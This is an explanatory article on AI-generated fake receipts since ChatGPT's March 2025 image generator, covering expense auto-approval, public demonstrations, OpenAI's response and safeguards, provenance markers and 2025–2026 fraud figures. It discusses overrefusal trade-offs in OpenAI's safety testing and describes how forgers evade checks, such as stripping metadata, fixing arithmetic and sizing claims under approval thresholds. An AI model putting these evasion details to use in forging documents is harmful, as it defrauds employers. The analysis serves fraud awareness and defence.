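# AI-generated fake receipts and documents in 2025, and what visible markers could have changed

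## How receipt images serve as proof, and how AI learned to make them

An AI-generated fake receipt is a picture of a receipt, made with an image generator, that someone submits as proof of a purchase. The purchase may never have happened, or it may have cost less than the picture shows. The same tools can produce invoices, medical notes, bank statements and identity cards. Image generators were widely used for years before 2025, but the text in their images was badly spelled, and a receipt is almost entirely text. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI gave its chat assistant, ChatGPT, an image generator that could produce correctly spelled text. By the autumn, expense software firms were reporting generated receipts in real claims.

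When critics objected, OpenAI pointed to information stored in its image files that identifies them as generated. A manager looking at the picture doesn't see that information, though she would see a mark in the picture itself. How much such a mark would have helped depends on which people or software examine a receipt between the purchase and the payment.

### From purchase to reimbursement

Receipts count as proof of an expense under tax rules and with employers. The 2004 edition of the US tax regulation *26 CFR 1.274-5* requires documentary evidence for any lodging on a business trip and for most other expenses of $75 or more. A document is ordinarily sufficient if it establishes the amount, date, place and essential character of the expense. The IRS, the US tax agency, tells taxpayers that an employer may want the same records as proof before reimbursing them.

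An employee who pays $62 for a client lunch with her own card photographs the receipt to claim the money back. SAP Concur (2024), a large seller of expense software, tells travellers to do this as they spend and leave the rest to a tool that uses optical character recognition, which turns pictures of letters into text. Computer scientists treat reading receipts this way as a standard problem. The *ICDAR2019 Competition on Scanned Receipt OCR and Information Extraction* (2021) supplied 1,000 scanned receipts, each with about four key fields, such as the name of the goods, the unit price and the total. For the lunch claim, the software produces a short record of the restaurant, the date and the $62 charge. The photo stays attached, but much of the later processing uses the record.

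Next the software compares the record with company rules, such as a limit on meals. SAP Concur's *Automate and take control of spending with Concur Expense* places this check before any manager's approval. According to Expensify's *Report Approvals*, that rival product also compares the amount it read from the receipt with the amount the employee entered, and sends any mismatch to a person. The image serves as evidence here because the software treats the printed total as fact and checks the employee's claim against it. But the employee supplied both the image and the entered amount, so a match shows only that the two are consistent.

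A small claim may then be approved without anyone looking at it. Sage Expense Management approves a report automatically, without placing it in the assigned approver's queue, when it triggers no policy, needs no more than one level of approval, contains no suspected duplicate and totals less than a threshold the company sets. SAP, Concur's parent company, has a similar minimum in its own travel software, and reports below it can skip both audit and approval. Oracle's *How You Set Up Expense Report Auditing* lists automatic approval among its audit categories. Expensify lets companies send a random share of compliant reports to a person, 5% by default. At that rate, if everything else is automatic, a false report that breaks no rule has a 5% chance of being seen by a person. Someone who files ten such reports has about a 60% chance that nobody sees any of them.

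Larger claims and claims that break a rule go to a manager. The University of Virginia's *Approve Expense Reports* (2023), for example, requires the receipt to be legible and itemised, to include the amount paid, and not to be an estimate or a proposal. The expense should also make business sense. A competent forgery meets all of these conditions. This is document-only review, in which the manager checks the document without asking the merchant, bank or authority that issued it.

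When an employee pays with a company card, the card company sends the transaction to the expense software, and Concur matches it with the receipt. The employer then has a second record that the employee did not write. The card record may not show what was on the bill, but an invented lunch has no matching card transaction. Fake receipts should therefore cause most of their damage where staff pay with their own money and claim it back.

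### Faking a receipt before 2025

Expense fraud is much older than AI image generators. The University of Technology Sydney's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) describes an employee who makes up a receipt for a business lunch that never happened, and cites a 2024 survey in which 24% of employees admitted to expense fraud. The skill needed to forge a receipt has changed over the decades. In *Faking Receipts with AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls that forgery once took special paper and printers, and that a UK company advertised its services to people covering up affairs. Once receipts came from computers, forgers needed some artistic ability to make them look right. Just before the new generators arrived, they needed photo-editing skills or had to pay an online vendor, according to Financial Times reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem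 for Businesses*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* says the older method took hours of expert work, which seems about right for a document made from scratch but far too long for changing a single digit.

Early image generators were no help to forgers because they could not render legible text. The best-known ones in 2022 were OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, whose developers listed this problem among its known limitations. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) traced much of the problem to the text encoder, which converts the user's words into numbers that guide the image. Popular encoders processed words or chunks of words as single units and received no direct information about the letters inside them. A model could therefore link the word "receipt" to the right kind of object without having a reliable way to spell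 it. The researchers trained image models with encoders that do receive the letters, and these rendered text much better. With encoders that worked purely letter by letter, however, the images followed the prompt less well when it asked for no text.

Progress over the next two years was slow compared with what a receipt requires. As of March 2024, *Glyph-ByT5* (2024) judged the spelling of leading general-purpose generators unsatisfactory, and most specialised systems could manage only single words or lines of fewer than about 20 characters. An ordinary restaurant receipt has a few hundred characters. Its prices must line up in a column, each on the same line as its item, and the figures have to add up. Forgeries from this period could be easy to spot. *AI Tools Fuel Expense Fraud*, from heise online, mentions that visible spelling errors used to expose them at once.

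### What changed on 25 March 2025

OpenAI showed GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, producing images as early as May 2024. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that the public release took another ten months and that Google released this capability first, in Gemini. The reach of OpenAI's release mattered as much as the technology. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the generator became the default in ChatGPT for both free and paying users. OpenAI has since moved to a later system, which it describes in *ChatGPT Images 2.0*.

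OpenAI calls the method "native" image generation. Previously, ChatGPT passed a written request to DALL·E 3, a separate model. With GPT-4o, the model that reads the conversation also makes the picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document that accompanied the launch, describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and the new generator as autoregressive. A diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans up the whole picture in repeated passes. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, much as a chat model writes a sentence. OpenAI has not published enough of the design to settle whether this change is why the spelling improved. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training data and scale may matter as much as architecture.

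Several of the abilities that OpenAI advertised are useful for making documents. The model renders text accurately in images and follows long, detailed instructions. OpenAI says it can handle 10 to 20 different objects in one image, while other systems struggle with 5 to 8. Its output can pass for a photograph, so a generated receipt can look like a photo of a paper one. The Decoder made one for an invented "Decoder Bar", with itemised drinks, tax and a total, on creased paper with shadows around it. The model can also edit uploaded pictures, and users can ask it to correct its own images over several turns of conversation.

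In the addendum, OpenAI names photorealism, the ability to transform uploaded images, and the ability to follow detailed instructions as sources of new risk. The risk areas it then discusses are child safety, artists' styles, public figures, bias, erotic content, violent or hateful imagery, and instructions for illicit activities. Forged documents are not among them.

Independent researchers tested the generator within weeks. Chen and colleagues compared it with rivals on posters with long texts. In two of their examples, GPT-4o got fewer than three characters wrong out of more than 100, while most competitors made many more errors or produced blurred patches. They also asked for realistic screenshots of the first pages of research papers, and GPT-4o produced cleaner layouts and more consistent text than Gemini 2.0 Flash and Playground-v3. The papers were among the most famous in machine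 learning, so GPT-4o may have partly memorized them. But *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test with a far less famous paper, and GPT-4o again produced a realistic page, with small faults in spacing and text overflow.

The model was weakest with numbers. When Cao and colleagues asked for charts of given data, it frequently misplaced points, mislabelled axes and drew values that did not match the request. They concluded that the generator was far from reliable enough for professional use. Both studies rest on hand-picked examples, and neither tried a receipt. A forger can still use an unreliable generator, because he needs only one good picture from many attempts and can check the figures himself before he submits it.

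### A whole receipt or one changed figure

Two kinds of forgery call for different defences, though people often treat them as one. Someone who generates a whole receipt has to invent the merchant, the address, the tax number, the items, the arithmetic and the paper, and could make a mistake in any of them. *Expenses fraud* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, advises reviewers to look for missing dates, VAT numbers and store numbers, for wear that is too uniform, and for receipts that do not fit the employee's known whereabouts. Most of these checks work because the receipt does not record a real purchase.

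When an employee inflates the total on a genuine receipt, the other details are still true. The restaurant exists, the VAT number is right, and the employee was there that day, so nearly every item on ICAEW's list shows nothing wrong. If the employee paid by card, the bank has a record of the true amount, but a reviewer who looks only at the document won't see it.

GPT-4o can attempt this kind of change too. Unlike a photo editor, which alters one patch and leaves the other pixels alone, it produces a related or modified picture from the uploaded photo, so details that nobody asked it to touch can shift. Cao and colleagues found that it usually replaced or removed the right object but sometimes distorted the surroundings or left residue. Chen and colleagues got several clean edits, one picture of poor quality and one that did not follow the instruction. These tests involved animals, accessories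 and backgrounds, so they are weak evidence of how well the model changes a single digit on thermal paper. For that job, an ordinary photo editor may well have remained the better tool in 2025, and its output would not carry any signal that AI companies add to their own images.

### Signals that can expose a fake

Provenance metadata records where an image came from. It is stored in the image file but isn't visible in the picture, so a person needs a suitable tool to read it. The main standard, C2PA (also known as Content Credentials), adds a cryptographic signature that lets software check who issued the information. OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to the generator's images since launch.

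An invisible watermark is a signal in an image's pixels that software can read but people cannot see. The main example is Google DeepMind's SynthID. Because the signal is part of the picture, it may survive a screenshot that strips the metadata. At launch, OpenAI's provenance measures were the metadata and an internal search tool. According to a later OpenAI help page, *C2PA nas imagens do ChatGPT*, the company's images now carry both C2PA and SynthID, but an image without either signal could still have come from OpenAI.

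A visible marker is anything in an image that shows a viewer that the document is generated or not real. It can be an overlay label placed on top of the image, such as a logo in a corner, or a built-in marker that is part of the document's content, such as the word SPECIMEN across the total or an openly fictional merchant name. The difference matters in expense claims because text-recognition software usually processes the receipt first. It could detect a word printed across the total but may not recognize a small logo.

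A detector is software that judges from the picture or its contents whether someone generated or altered the document, without relying on a signal that the generator put there. It may look for inconsistent lighting, texture or alignment. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an image divided into five flat regions of colour. The result looked correct but contained 22,716 distinct colours, which hints that generated images might contain traces a detector could find. A detector needs no cooperation from the company that made the generator, so in principle it can also catch images from a model that adds no signal, or images altered with a photo editor. However, its judgment is an estimate that can be wrong, and some of the errors will affect people who submitted genuine receipts.

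## The steakhouse receipt of March 2025 and OpenAI's reply

Four days after the release, on 29 March 2025, Deedy Das posted on X a ChatGPT-generated image of a receipt for a fictitious meal at Epic Steakhouse, a real restaurant in San Francisco. The receipt listed the dishes, a subtotal, tax, a tip and a total of $277.02. Das, an investor at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, wrote that too many real-world checks accept "real images" as proof and that the era of relying on them was over. The Daily Dot's *‘The era of fraud is here’* (2025) reported that the post had more than 2.3 million views within five days.

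Das also published his three-sentence request. He asked for a photorealistic iPhone picture of a wrinkled receipt on a wooden table, gave the total, the restaurant and the address, and told the model to make the math add up. Fixing the total makes the task harder, because the prices, tax and tip have to sum to it. Futurism's *OpenAI's New Image Generator Is Incredible for Creating Fraudulent Documents* (2025) found at least the subtotal correct. The request didn't mention an expense claim, so a filter looking for signs of fraud would have had very little to detect.

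### The first receipts

People on X found faults quickly. One pointed out that nothing at Epic costs less than $10, though only someone who knows the menu would notice this. Michael Gofman thought the letters were too perfect and seemed to hover above the paper instead of bending with it. Neowin's *OpenAI defends usage of improved image generator to create fake receipts* supports this suspicion by explaining that many receipt printers make text by heating spots on thermal paper, which gives a less crisp result than laser printing. Within hours of Das's post, on the same day, Gofman posted his own version without that flaw, adding stains, more grain and softer text.

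The technology site TechCrunch also tried the generator, with a worse result. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Can Make Fake Receipts So Good, They're Dangerous For Shops*, TechCrunch's receipt for an Applebee's restaurant in San Francisco had a comma in the total instead of a decimal point, and the figures did not add up. A manager who checked the sum would catch the error, but expense software that reads only the merchant, date and total might miss it. A forger would also see the picture before submitting it, and IBTimes UK notes that he could correct a few figures in a photo editor or give the model more specific instructions.

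Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) shows the effect of those further instructions in a reporter's test. The first receipt, for two coffees from Philz Coffee, a real chain, lacked the logo and the chain's own names for its coffees, and its address did not exist. After some prompting, the receipt became more believable, and ChatGPT added the real logo without objection. Anyone planning to claim for the coffees could look up most of what the first version lacked.

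The Decoder had named its invented bar after itself, so its readers could tell the bar was fictional. An accountant who has never heard of the site would see an ordinary name for a bar. An invented merchant therefore works as a built-in marker only if a stranger would recognize the name as fictional. Exposing "Decoder Bar" would require a search for the business, which goes beyond document-only review. The fact-checkers at Black Dot Research ran a similar test under their own name. In *Can fake receipts be generated on ChatGPT and used for fraud?* (2025), they report a wrong phone number and an inaccurate logo on a receipt that still looked fairly plausible at a glance.

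The most convincing example came from France and was an edit of a real receipt. Raphael Chenol, a LinkedIn user, gave ChatGPT his receipt from the Hippopotamus steakhouse and asked for a different price and date. ChatGPT changed the date from 2 December 2024 to 27 March 2025. Black Dot Research found the result far more realistic than Das's picture because it started from an actual photo, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* also said that recreating an existing receipt seemed to be the most effective method. ChatGPT had only two fields to get right. With both changed, an old meal could support a second claim, and a duplicate check that compares dates and amounts would not flag it.

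All of these pictures are demonstrations that people chose to publish, and the press accounts do not give the number of failed attempts behind Chenol's. The pictures show that the generator could produce a usable fake, but give little indication of how reliably it did so. The Decoder and Futurism also reported generated medical prescriptions. Black Dot Research had found no verified case of actual fraud by 2 April, and the researchers and security vendors who spoke to Axios that week had seen no clear case either. OpenAI was therefore responding to a warning before any victim was known.

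### What OpenAI answered

TechCrunch asked OpenAI why ChatGPT makes fake receipts when the company's policies forbid fraud. IBTimes UK and Firstpost's *ChatGPT-4o can generate realistic fake receipts* (2025) report the four-part reply from OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson.

Her first point was that all images from ChatGPT contain metadata showing where they came from. OpenAI told TechRadar that this meant C2PA metadata. The claim fits what the company had announced at launch, and The Decoder confirmed with a verification tool that the metadata was readable. But the metadata helps only someone who already suspects an image and looks up its origin, and a manager approving 40 lunch receipts has no particular reason to suspect any one of them. TechRadar's writer also objected that exporting an image without its metadata takes one click, and ordinary handling can remove it unintentionally.

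Christianson also said that OpenAI takes action when users break its rules. The company told TechRadar that it monitors image generations "on and off our platform" and uses internal tools to verify that its products made them. But OpenAI allowed users to make pictures of receipts, and the fraud begins when someone attaches one to a claim in an employer's private system, which OpenAI would not normally see. Someone at the employer would probably have to suspect the receipt and report it before OpenAI learned of it, and by then the employer's own check has already worked. Closing the account could still stop a repeat offender, though he could open another.

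OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, dated July 2025, prohibits using its image tools to defraud, scam or mislead, and treats hiding the use of AI as part of the offence. Someone who strips an image's metadata and then files a false claim therefore breaks the rule twice. But the ban on hiding AI use probably wouldn't worry a person who has already decided to commit fraud.

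The third point was that OpenAI wants to "give users as much creative freedom as possible". A spokesperson used the same phrase to Axios, and Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at the company, had made a much fuller case for it in launch week. Her *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) describes a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing real-world harm. Jang argues that employees of an AI lab should not be the arbiters of what people may create, because after every launch users find good uses that the lab never imagined. She also thinks the usual way of weighing risks undervalues small benefits, because everyday uses nearly always lose when each is compared with a hypothetical worst case, and nobody counts the things that people never got to make. She discusses public figures, offensive content, hate symbols and minors, but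 not documents.

Finally, OpenAI suggested that fake receipts have honest uses, such as "teaching people about financial literacy", original art and product advertisements. This attracted most of the mockery, although it was the only one of the four points in which OpenAI gave a reason for wanting such an image. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI was still pointing to enforcement and metadata in its reply to the Financial Times in October 2025.

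### The system card behind the answer

On launch day, OpenAI had described four safeguards in the addendum to the GPT-4o system card. First, the chat model can refuse a request before image generation starts. Second, if the model passes the request on, classifiers can block the prompt. Third, after an image is generated, other classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies can block it from reaching the user. Fourth, tighter limits apply to users OpenAI believes are under 18.

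OpenAI tested these layers by measuring how often the system avoids producing images that violate policy and how often it avoids refusing requests that policy allows. It tested the blocking filters alone and again with the chat model's refusals added. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Test prompts | Violations avoided, filters only | Violations avoided, refusals added | Wrong refusals avoided, filters only | Wrong refusals avoided, refusals added |
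|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers trying to break the rules | 95.5 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| From automated attacks | 96.9 | 97.5 | 89.9 | 83.0 |
| Modelled on real-world use | 92.9 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

These numbers give the creative-freedom argument some support. On the human testers' prompts, adding refusals cut violations from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. So refusing more does block more legitimate requests, at least near the boundary of the rules, but on prompts modelled on ordinary use the increase was tiny.

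For receipts, though, the scores are almost useless, because both measure only how well the system followed OpenAI's policy. Christianson's reply implies that the policy allowed mock receipts. If so, an automated grader should have counted Das's steakhouse receipt as a success and a refusal to make it as an error. A system could then score 100% on both measures while producing flawless receipts for anyone who asked.

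OpenAI reported no separate test for forged documents. The nearest category is "instructions for illicit activities", with 25 prompts from human testers and 309 automated ones, compared with 1,266 and 1,627 for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. It covers advice on things like weapons and theft, and a fake receipt contains no advice. Testers may have tried documents under another heading, but no results for them were published. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) both name more convincing deepfakes as the new risk, and neither gives a figure for forged documents. The September card for version 2.5 has a broad "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing" category, where 2.86% of deliberately adversarial prompts to the main model led to an unsafe image that the safeguards missed. That was the highest rate of any category listed, but OpenAI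 doesn't break it down, so the share involving forged documents is unknown.

The very short provenance section of the March 2025 card lists only C2PA metadata and internal tooling. According to OpenAI's launch post, the internal search tool uses technical attributes of the generated images. The Decoder wrote that it was unclear who used this tool, when and for what. An accountant would have had to rely on OpenAI for any result from it. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that provenance has no single solution, but it listed no marker that a person could see in the image.

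Christianson's reply was thus a fair summary of what the company had built, but the design had a gap. The four safeguards determine whether a user gets an image, and the provenance measures help to identify it afterwards. Neither limits how real an image may look if policy allows it.

When the Axios reporter asked for a replica of a New Jersey driver's licence, ChatGPT declined and instead offered a generic identity-card template with a fictional name, which the reporter did not find very believable. The template would still have been useful to an honest user who wanted a sample card for a training slide. But ChatGPT gave the same reporter the Philz receipt with the real logo, and a document stating that Apple had hired someone as a software engineer, including a name and salary.

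### How far the financial-literacy argument goes

A teacher who wants her class to work out a 20% tip needs a receipt with a few dishes, a subtotal, tax and an empty line for the tip. She knows the receipt is fictional because she asked for it, and she can tell the class. The lesson would work just as well with the word SPECIMEN across the total, or with a restaurant named "Imaginary Diner" instead of the name and address of Epic Steakhouse.

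Whoever asks ChatGPT for the picture knows that it is generated, but the picture can reach people who don't. An accountant who finds it attached to an expense report never saw the request. She cannot tell a teacher's handout from a false claim, because the difference is in what the requester intended. With a visible marker, she would at least know that the picture is generated, even if she didn't think to check the metadata. Financial literacy is a good reason to let ChatGPT make the image, but not a reason to make it indistinguishable from a photo of a real receipt.

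OpenAI's position is considerably stronger without the classroom example, because some honest uses do need realism. TechRadar's writer could imagine fake receipts as props for real or virtual staging, and a film prop with SPECIMEN across it is useless in a close-up. The Daily Dot mentions training people to spot fraud, and trainees who practise on marked fakes will mostly learn to look for the mark. Some generated documents may not be fake. A plumber could have ChatGPT draw up an invoice for a job she did, and a compulsory marker would make it look fake. Jang's point about unforeseen uses also applies, since nobody at OpenAI could list all such cases in advance.

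One objection to marking ChatGPT's receipts is that a determined forger could use a photo editor, which puts no warning on a receipt with an altered total, so the marker would mainly inconvenience people who meant no harm. This objection is close to decisive for the Hippopotamus receipt, since editors could already make that kind of change well. It is much weaker for the Epic receipt, which would take skill and time to build in an editor but took Das only three sentences. A marker would deter people who would file a false claim if it took a minute but not if it took an evening. In April 2025 nobody had published a count of such people, and both sides of the argument largely assumed a number that supported their position.

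The realism argument justifies giving unmarked receipts to some users, but not to everyone by default. If anyone could get one by typing "leave out the marker", forgers would do so too. A working exception would need some restriction, such as verified accounts for film studios and fraud trainers, which would cost money and annoy customers. OpenAI later made unmarked images the default, and now explains on a help page that users can have a visible watermark if they ask for one in the prompt. Someone padding an expense report won't ask for one, though a careful teacher might.

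## Fake receipts in expense claims, from 2025 to 2026

In early April 2025, Black Dot Research found no verified case of fraud using an AI-generated receipt. By October, several expense software firms were finding such receipts in claims from real employees. Most later coverage repeats the numbers from a Financial Times article, *New image-generating AIs are being used for fake expense reports* (Criddle, 2025). AppZen, which audits expense claims for large companies, said that fake AI receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none in 2024. Ramp, which sells payment software to businesses, had flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days.

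The expense firms also showed the newspaper some of the receipts. According to the passage Schneier quotes, these had wrinkled paper, signatures and itemised dishes that matched real menus. Das's steakhouse receipt was wrinkled too, but someone who knew the restaurant could tell the prices were wrong.

### What the autumn figures counted

AppZen's 14% is a share of the documents its software had already flagged as suspected fraud. Notebookcheck's *AI fraud* reported it as a share of all the receipts AppZen reviews, which would make about one in seven a generated fake. Other firms' rates are much lower. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025), a New York Times article from September, reports that Expensify detects hundreds of generated receipts a month among millions. Even 999 out of two million would be only one in 2,000. SAP Concur's audit tool, Verify,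 flagged about 1% of the receipts it checked as potentially generated, at least 20 times Expensify's rate. The two firms have different customers, but they probably also differ in how suspicious a receipt must be before they count it.

AppZen told the New York Times that AI chatbots had produced about 30% of the fraudulent receipts it was catching, a higher share than the Financial Times reported. The Financial Times figure was a share of "documents", which may include papers other than receipts. That would lower the share, but neither article explains the gap.

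According to the New York Times article, AppZen's total catch of fraudulent receipts had grown by about 30% since May 2024. If the firm caught 100 fakes in a given period before, it would now catch 130, of which 39 (30%) would be AI-generated and 91 would be older kinds. On these numbers, generated receipts mostly added to the older fakes and replaced few of them, though better detection could account for some of the increase.

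The million dollars Ramp flagged has little to do with employees' receipts. According to PYMNTS's *Ramp Adds AI Agents for Invoice Processing*, the flags came from software that handles suppliers' bills, at customers who had early access to it. The software uses data such as payment history to look for suspicious invoices and vendor changes. Bloomberg Law's *Fintech Ramp Launches Fraud Fighting, Bill Payment AI Agents* (2025) describes the crime it is meant to stop, in which an outsider sends a false invoice in a real supplier's name and the company pays into the outsider's account. Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* also mentions fake vendors and changed bank details. An account number on an invoice can be changed without an image generator, and Ramp's total does not separate the invoices that involved one. TechRadar's *Workers are scamming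 their employers using AI-generated fake expense receipts* nevertheless presents the total as support for AppZen's finding.

### From none to 70.8%

In June 2026, the trade magazine Accounting Today published a longer data series from AppZen. According to Business2Community, AI-generated receipts rose from 0% of flagged fakes in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. In April 2026, they first outnumbered template fakes, which people make by copying or altering a ready-made receipt layout. AppZen counted 1,471 generated receipts, which 745 employees at 174 companies used to claim $148,143. Business2Community says this total covers the whole period from March 2025, while Thrift (2026), in *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud*, says it covers the last 12 months.

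The 70.8% describes only the end of the period, so press reports can't be quite right when they say it is "based on" the 1,471 receipts. Generated fakes were in the minority until April, so their share over the whole period must be lower. It is unclear how many flagged receipts the final share is based on. The total averages 105 to 123 generated receipts a month, so a monthly share may be based on a few hundred documents, and one person submitting many fakes could shift it noticeably.

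The zero at the start is also less informative than it looks. ChatGPT's new generator came out on 25 March 2025, so hardly anyone could have filed a receipt from it that month. AppZen started work on a tool for detecting chatbot receipts only after its chief executive, Anant Kale, saw social media posts explaining how to make them. The Star reports that Expensify added detection in April and that SAP Concur extended a similar capability to all Verify users in September. Part of the early rise therefore reflects better detection. Better detection is a weaker explanation for the later rise, since AppZen already had a detector in September 2025 and the share has at least doubled since then.

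The headline of PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) overstates the result, because much expense fraud uses genuine receipts, for example when an employee claims a family dinner as a client dinner or submits the same bill twice. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* mentions finding "hundreds of thousands" of images in a passage about altered and resubmitted receipts. If those images are altered or resubmitted receipts, 1,471 generated receipts are a tiny part of what the firm catches. Thrift cites an estimate that AI-generated documents account for $175 million of a $3.5 billion exposure to travel and expense fraud, or 5%, but does not name the study behind it.

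### Who filed them, and for how much

AppZen's totals average about $101 per receipt, $199 and two receipts per employee, and $851 per company. These are amounts claimed, so the companies' losses may have been smaller. One customer, among the ten largest US companies by revenue, accounts for nearly a quarter of both the receipts and the money. The table shows figures from Thrift and others calculated from them by division.

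| Group | Generated receipts | Employees | Amount claimed | Per receipt | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 174 companies | 1,471 | 745 | $148,143 | $101 | $199 |
| The Fortune 10 company | 340 | 142 | $34,953 | $103 | $246 |
| The other 173 companies | 1,131 | 603 | $113,190 | $100 | $188 |
| One telecom employee in Australia | 11 | 1 | $12,900 | $1,173 | $12,900 |

The Australian employee filed fewer than 1% of the receipts but claimed nearly 9% of the money. That one person may largely explain why Australia ranks second among countries by value in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, although it is not in the top five by number.

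Most generated receipts in AppZen's published figures were small, but the larger ones accounted for most of the money claimed. The median was $32, and the average was $101, clearly lower than the $182 average for template fakes. Half of the generated receipts were for $32 or less, so together they can't have claimed more than about $23,600, or 16% of the total. The other half must then have averaged about $170, close to the template figure. Many accounts conclude that forgers have moved to tiny sums, but they compare the $32 median with the $182 average, and AppZen's published figures include no median for template fakes.

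Small fake claims matter because companies may approve them automatically. According to CTMfile, AppZen's chief technology officer, Kunal Verma, calls the fakes "deliberately sized to slip under most companies’ auto-approval thresholds". One employee of a European optical retailer filed 45 fake receipts in 15 expense reports. The receipts averaged just under $50, so each report contained, on average, three fakes worth less than $150 in total. If the company had approved small reports automatically and sent a random 5% (Expensify's default) to a person for review, there would have been a 46% chance that nobody reviewed any of the 15. At the 10% rate that Thrift suggests, the chance falls to 21%.

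The amounts alone don't prove that employees aim for the threshold. Real lunches and taxi rides are cheap too, and there are no figures for genuine claims to compare with the fakes. Verma's other explanation is more convincing. Thrift quotes him as saying that AI had replaced the single fake big enough to be worth the risk with "a pile of tiny ones nobody bothers to review". Few people would have spent an evening forging a receipt for $32, but once it took a minute, that sum was worth the effort, even for someone who didn't know about an approval threshold.

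But "pile" describes only some of the employees. At one Fortune 10 company, 41% of those caught were repeat offenders. AppZen caught the other 59% only once, though they may have filed other fake receipts that it missed.

Some of the fakes are for expenses other than meals and travel. Thrift lists false bills from the US telecom brands AT&T and Xfinity, which an employee could claim every month. In other cases, forgers add a visible fake watermark from scanning software to make a generated image look like a scan of a paper receipt.

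### Three reasons for faking a receipt

AppZen's counts don't show why people made the receipts, but Emburse, another expense software firm, commissioned a survey that asked them. Atomik Research questioned 1,000 professional employees online in each of the US and the UK between 5 and 8 May 2026, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. In the US, 40% said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense. The UK figure was 29%, but Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* (2026) words it as "generate or manipulate", which could include small edits to real receipts.

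Among all US respondents, 19% had invented a purchase, 15% had raised the value of a real one and 6% had replaced a receipt they had lost. PYMNTS and Business2Community both describe these figures as shares of the people who admitted faking a receipt, but they must be shares of all US respondents because they add up to 40%, the share who admitted it. Among those who admitted it, about 48% had invented a purchase, 38% had raised an amount and 15% had replaced a lost receipt.

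The cost to the employer depends on why the employee faked the receipt. An invented lunch costs its whole price, while a $62 lunch claimed at $92 costs $30. A replacement for a lost receipt costs nothing if the employee remembers the amount correctly, though the employer then has a false document in its tax records. Software that recognises generated images would flag all three, so employees had probably spent some of AppZen's $148,143 on business.

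Kale told the New York Times that employees commonly make their first fake for a legitimate expense, perhaps because they lost the receipt, and do it again when nobody notices. Lost receipts are the rarest reason in the survey, but both can be true because each respondent apparently counts under only one reason. Someone who began with a lost taxi receipt and later invented a dinner could appear among the 19%. In a more extreme case, AppZen found a batch of generated hotel and airfare receipts for Bangkok, a city the employee had not visited.

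Money trouble may be another part of the explanation. Emburse found that 27% of US employees had passed off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances, 3 points more than in its 2024 survey. The increase is within the margin of error, and it is small for two years in which forging a receipt became almost effortless. This suggests that generators were more a new method for people who already cheated than a reason for others to start. The comparison is rough because a different polling company, YouGov, ran the 2024 survey.

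### Why the survey and the counts disagree

CTMfile quotes Verma as saying that fake receipts remain "an extremely small percentage of all receipts submitted by employees". Verma's firm sells fraud detection and would gain from a larger problem, so this remark deserves more trust than most in the field. But it is hard to reconcile with a survey in which two in five American professionals admit to submitting fake receipts.

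Counting people and receipts separately resolves some of the conflict, because fakes can be a small share of all receipts even if many employees occasionally submit one. Suppose that every employee had filed 40 receipts since the generator came out, and that 40% of employees had faked one of theirs. Fakes would then be 1% of all receipts, which is the share that SAP Concur flagged in 2025.

If the survey is right, AppZen misses nearly all the employees who fake receipts. It caught an average of about four at each company, but the survey's rate implies that in a company where 10,000 people file expenses, 4,000 have faked a receipt at some point. Even the 142 people caught at the Fortune 10 company would be under 4% of that, and such a company probably has far more than 10,000 claimants.

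AppZen's software may well miss many fake receipts. The company says it will catch a generated image that still contains metadata. The software also looks for sums that don't add up, missing information, and differences from genuine receipts of the same merchant. Newer checks look for patterns typical of chatbot-generated receipts, such as the same server's name on many restaurant receipts. An employee who uploads ChatGPT's file directly is therefore easy to catch, but one who takes a screenshot, corrects the arithmetic and changes the server's name is much harder to catch. According to Sacra, a research firm, AppZen's system approves low-risk expenses automatically and sends only exceptions to people. If it rates a good forgery as low-risk, the claim is approved and isn't counted as a fake.

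Uneven detection can also distort the 70.8%. If half of all fakes were generated and half were made from templates, and software caught 70% of the generated ones and 29% of the others, generated receipts would make up 71% of the fakes caught. The true share could just as well be higher than AppZen's figure, because template fakes may be easier to recognise when many people use the same layouts, while carefully made generated ones get through.

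The survey also has weaknesses. Emburse states that 9% of respondents had built their own AI tools to generate fake receipts. That would be almost a quarter of the Americans who admitted faking a receipt, which is hard to believe when a free chatbot can do the job. Some respondents may have counted a saved prompt as a tool or answered carelessly. The survey's combined figure for inventing purchases and raising amounts with AI is 34%, whereas two years earlier, in the survey cited by the University of Technology Sydney, only 24% admitted to expense fraud of any kind.

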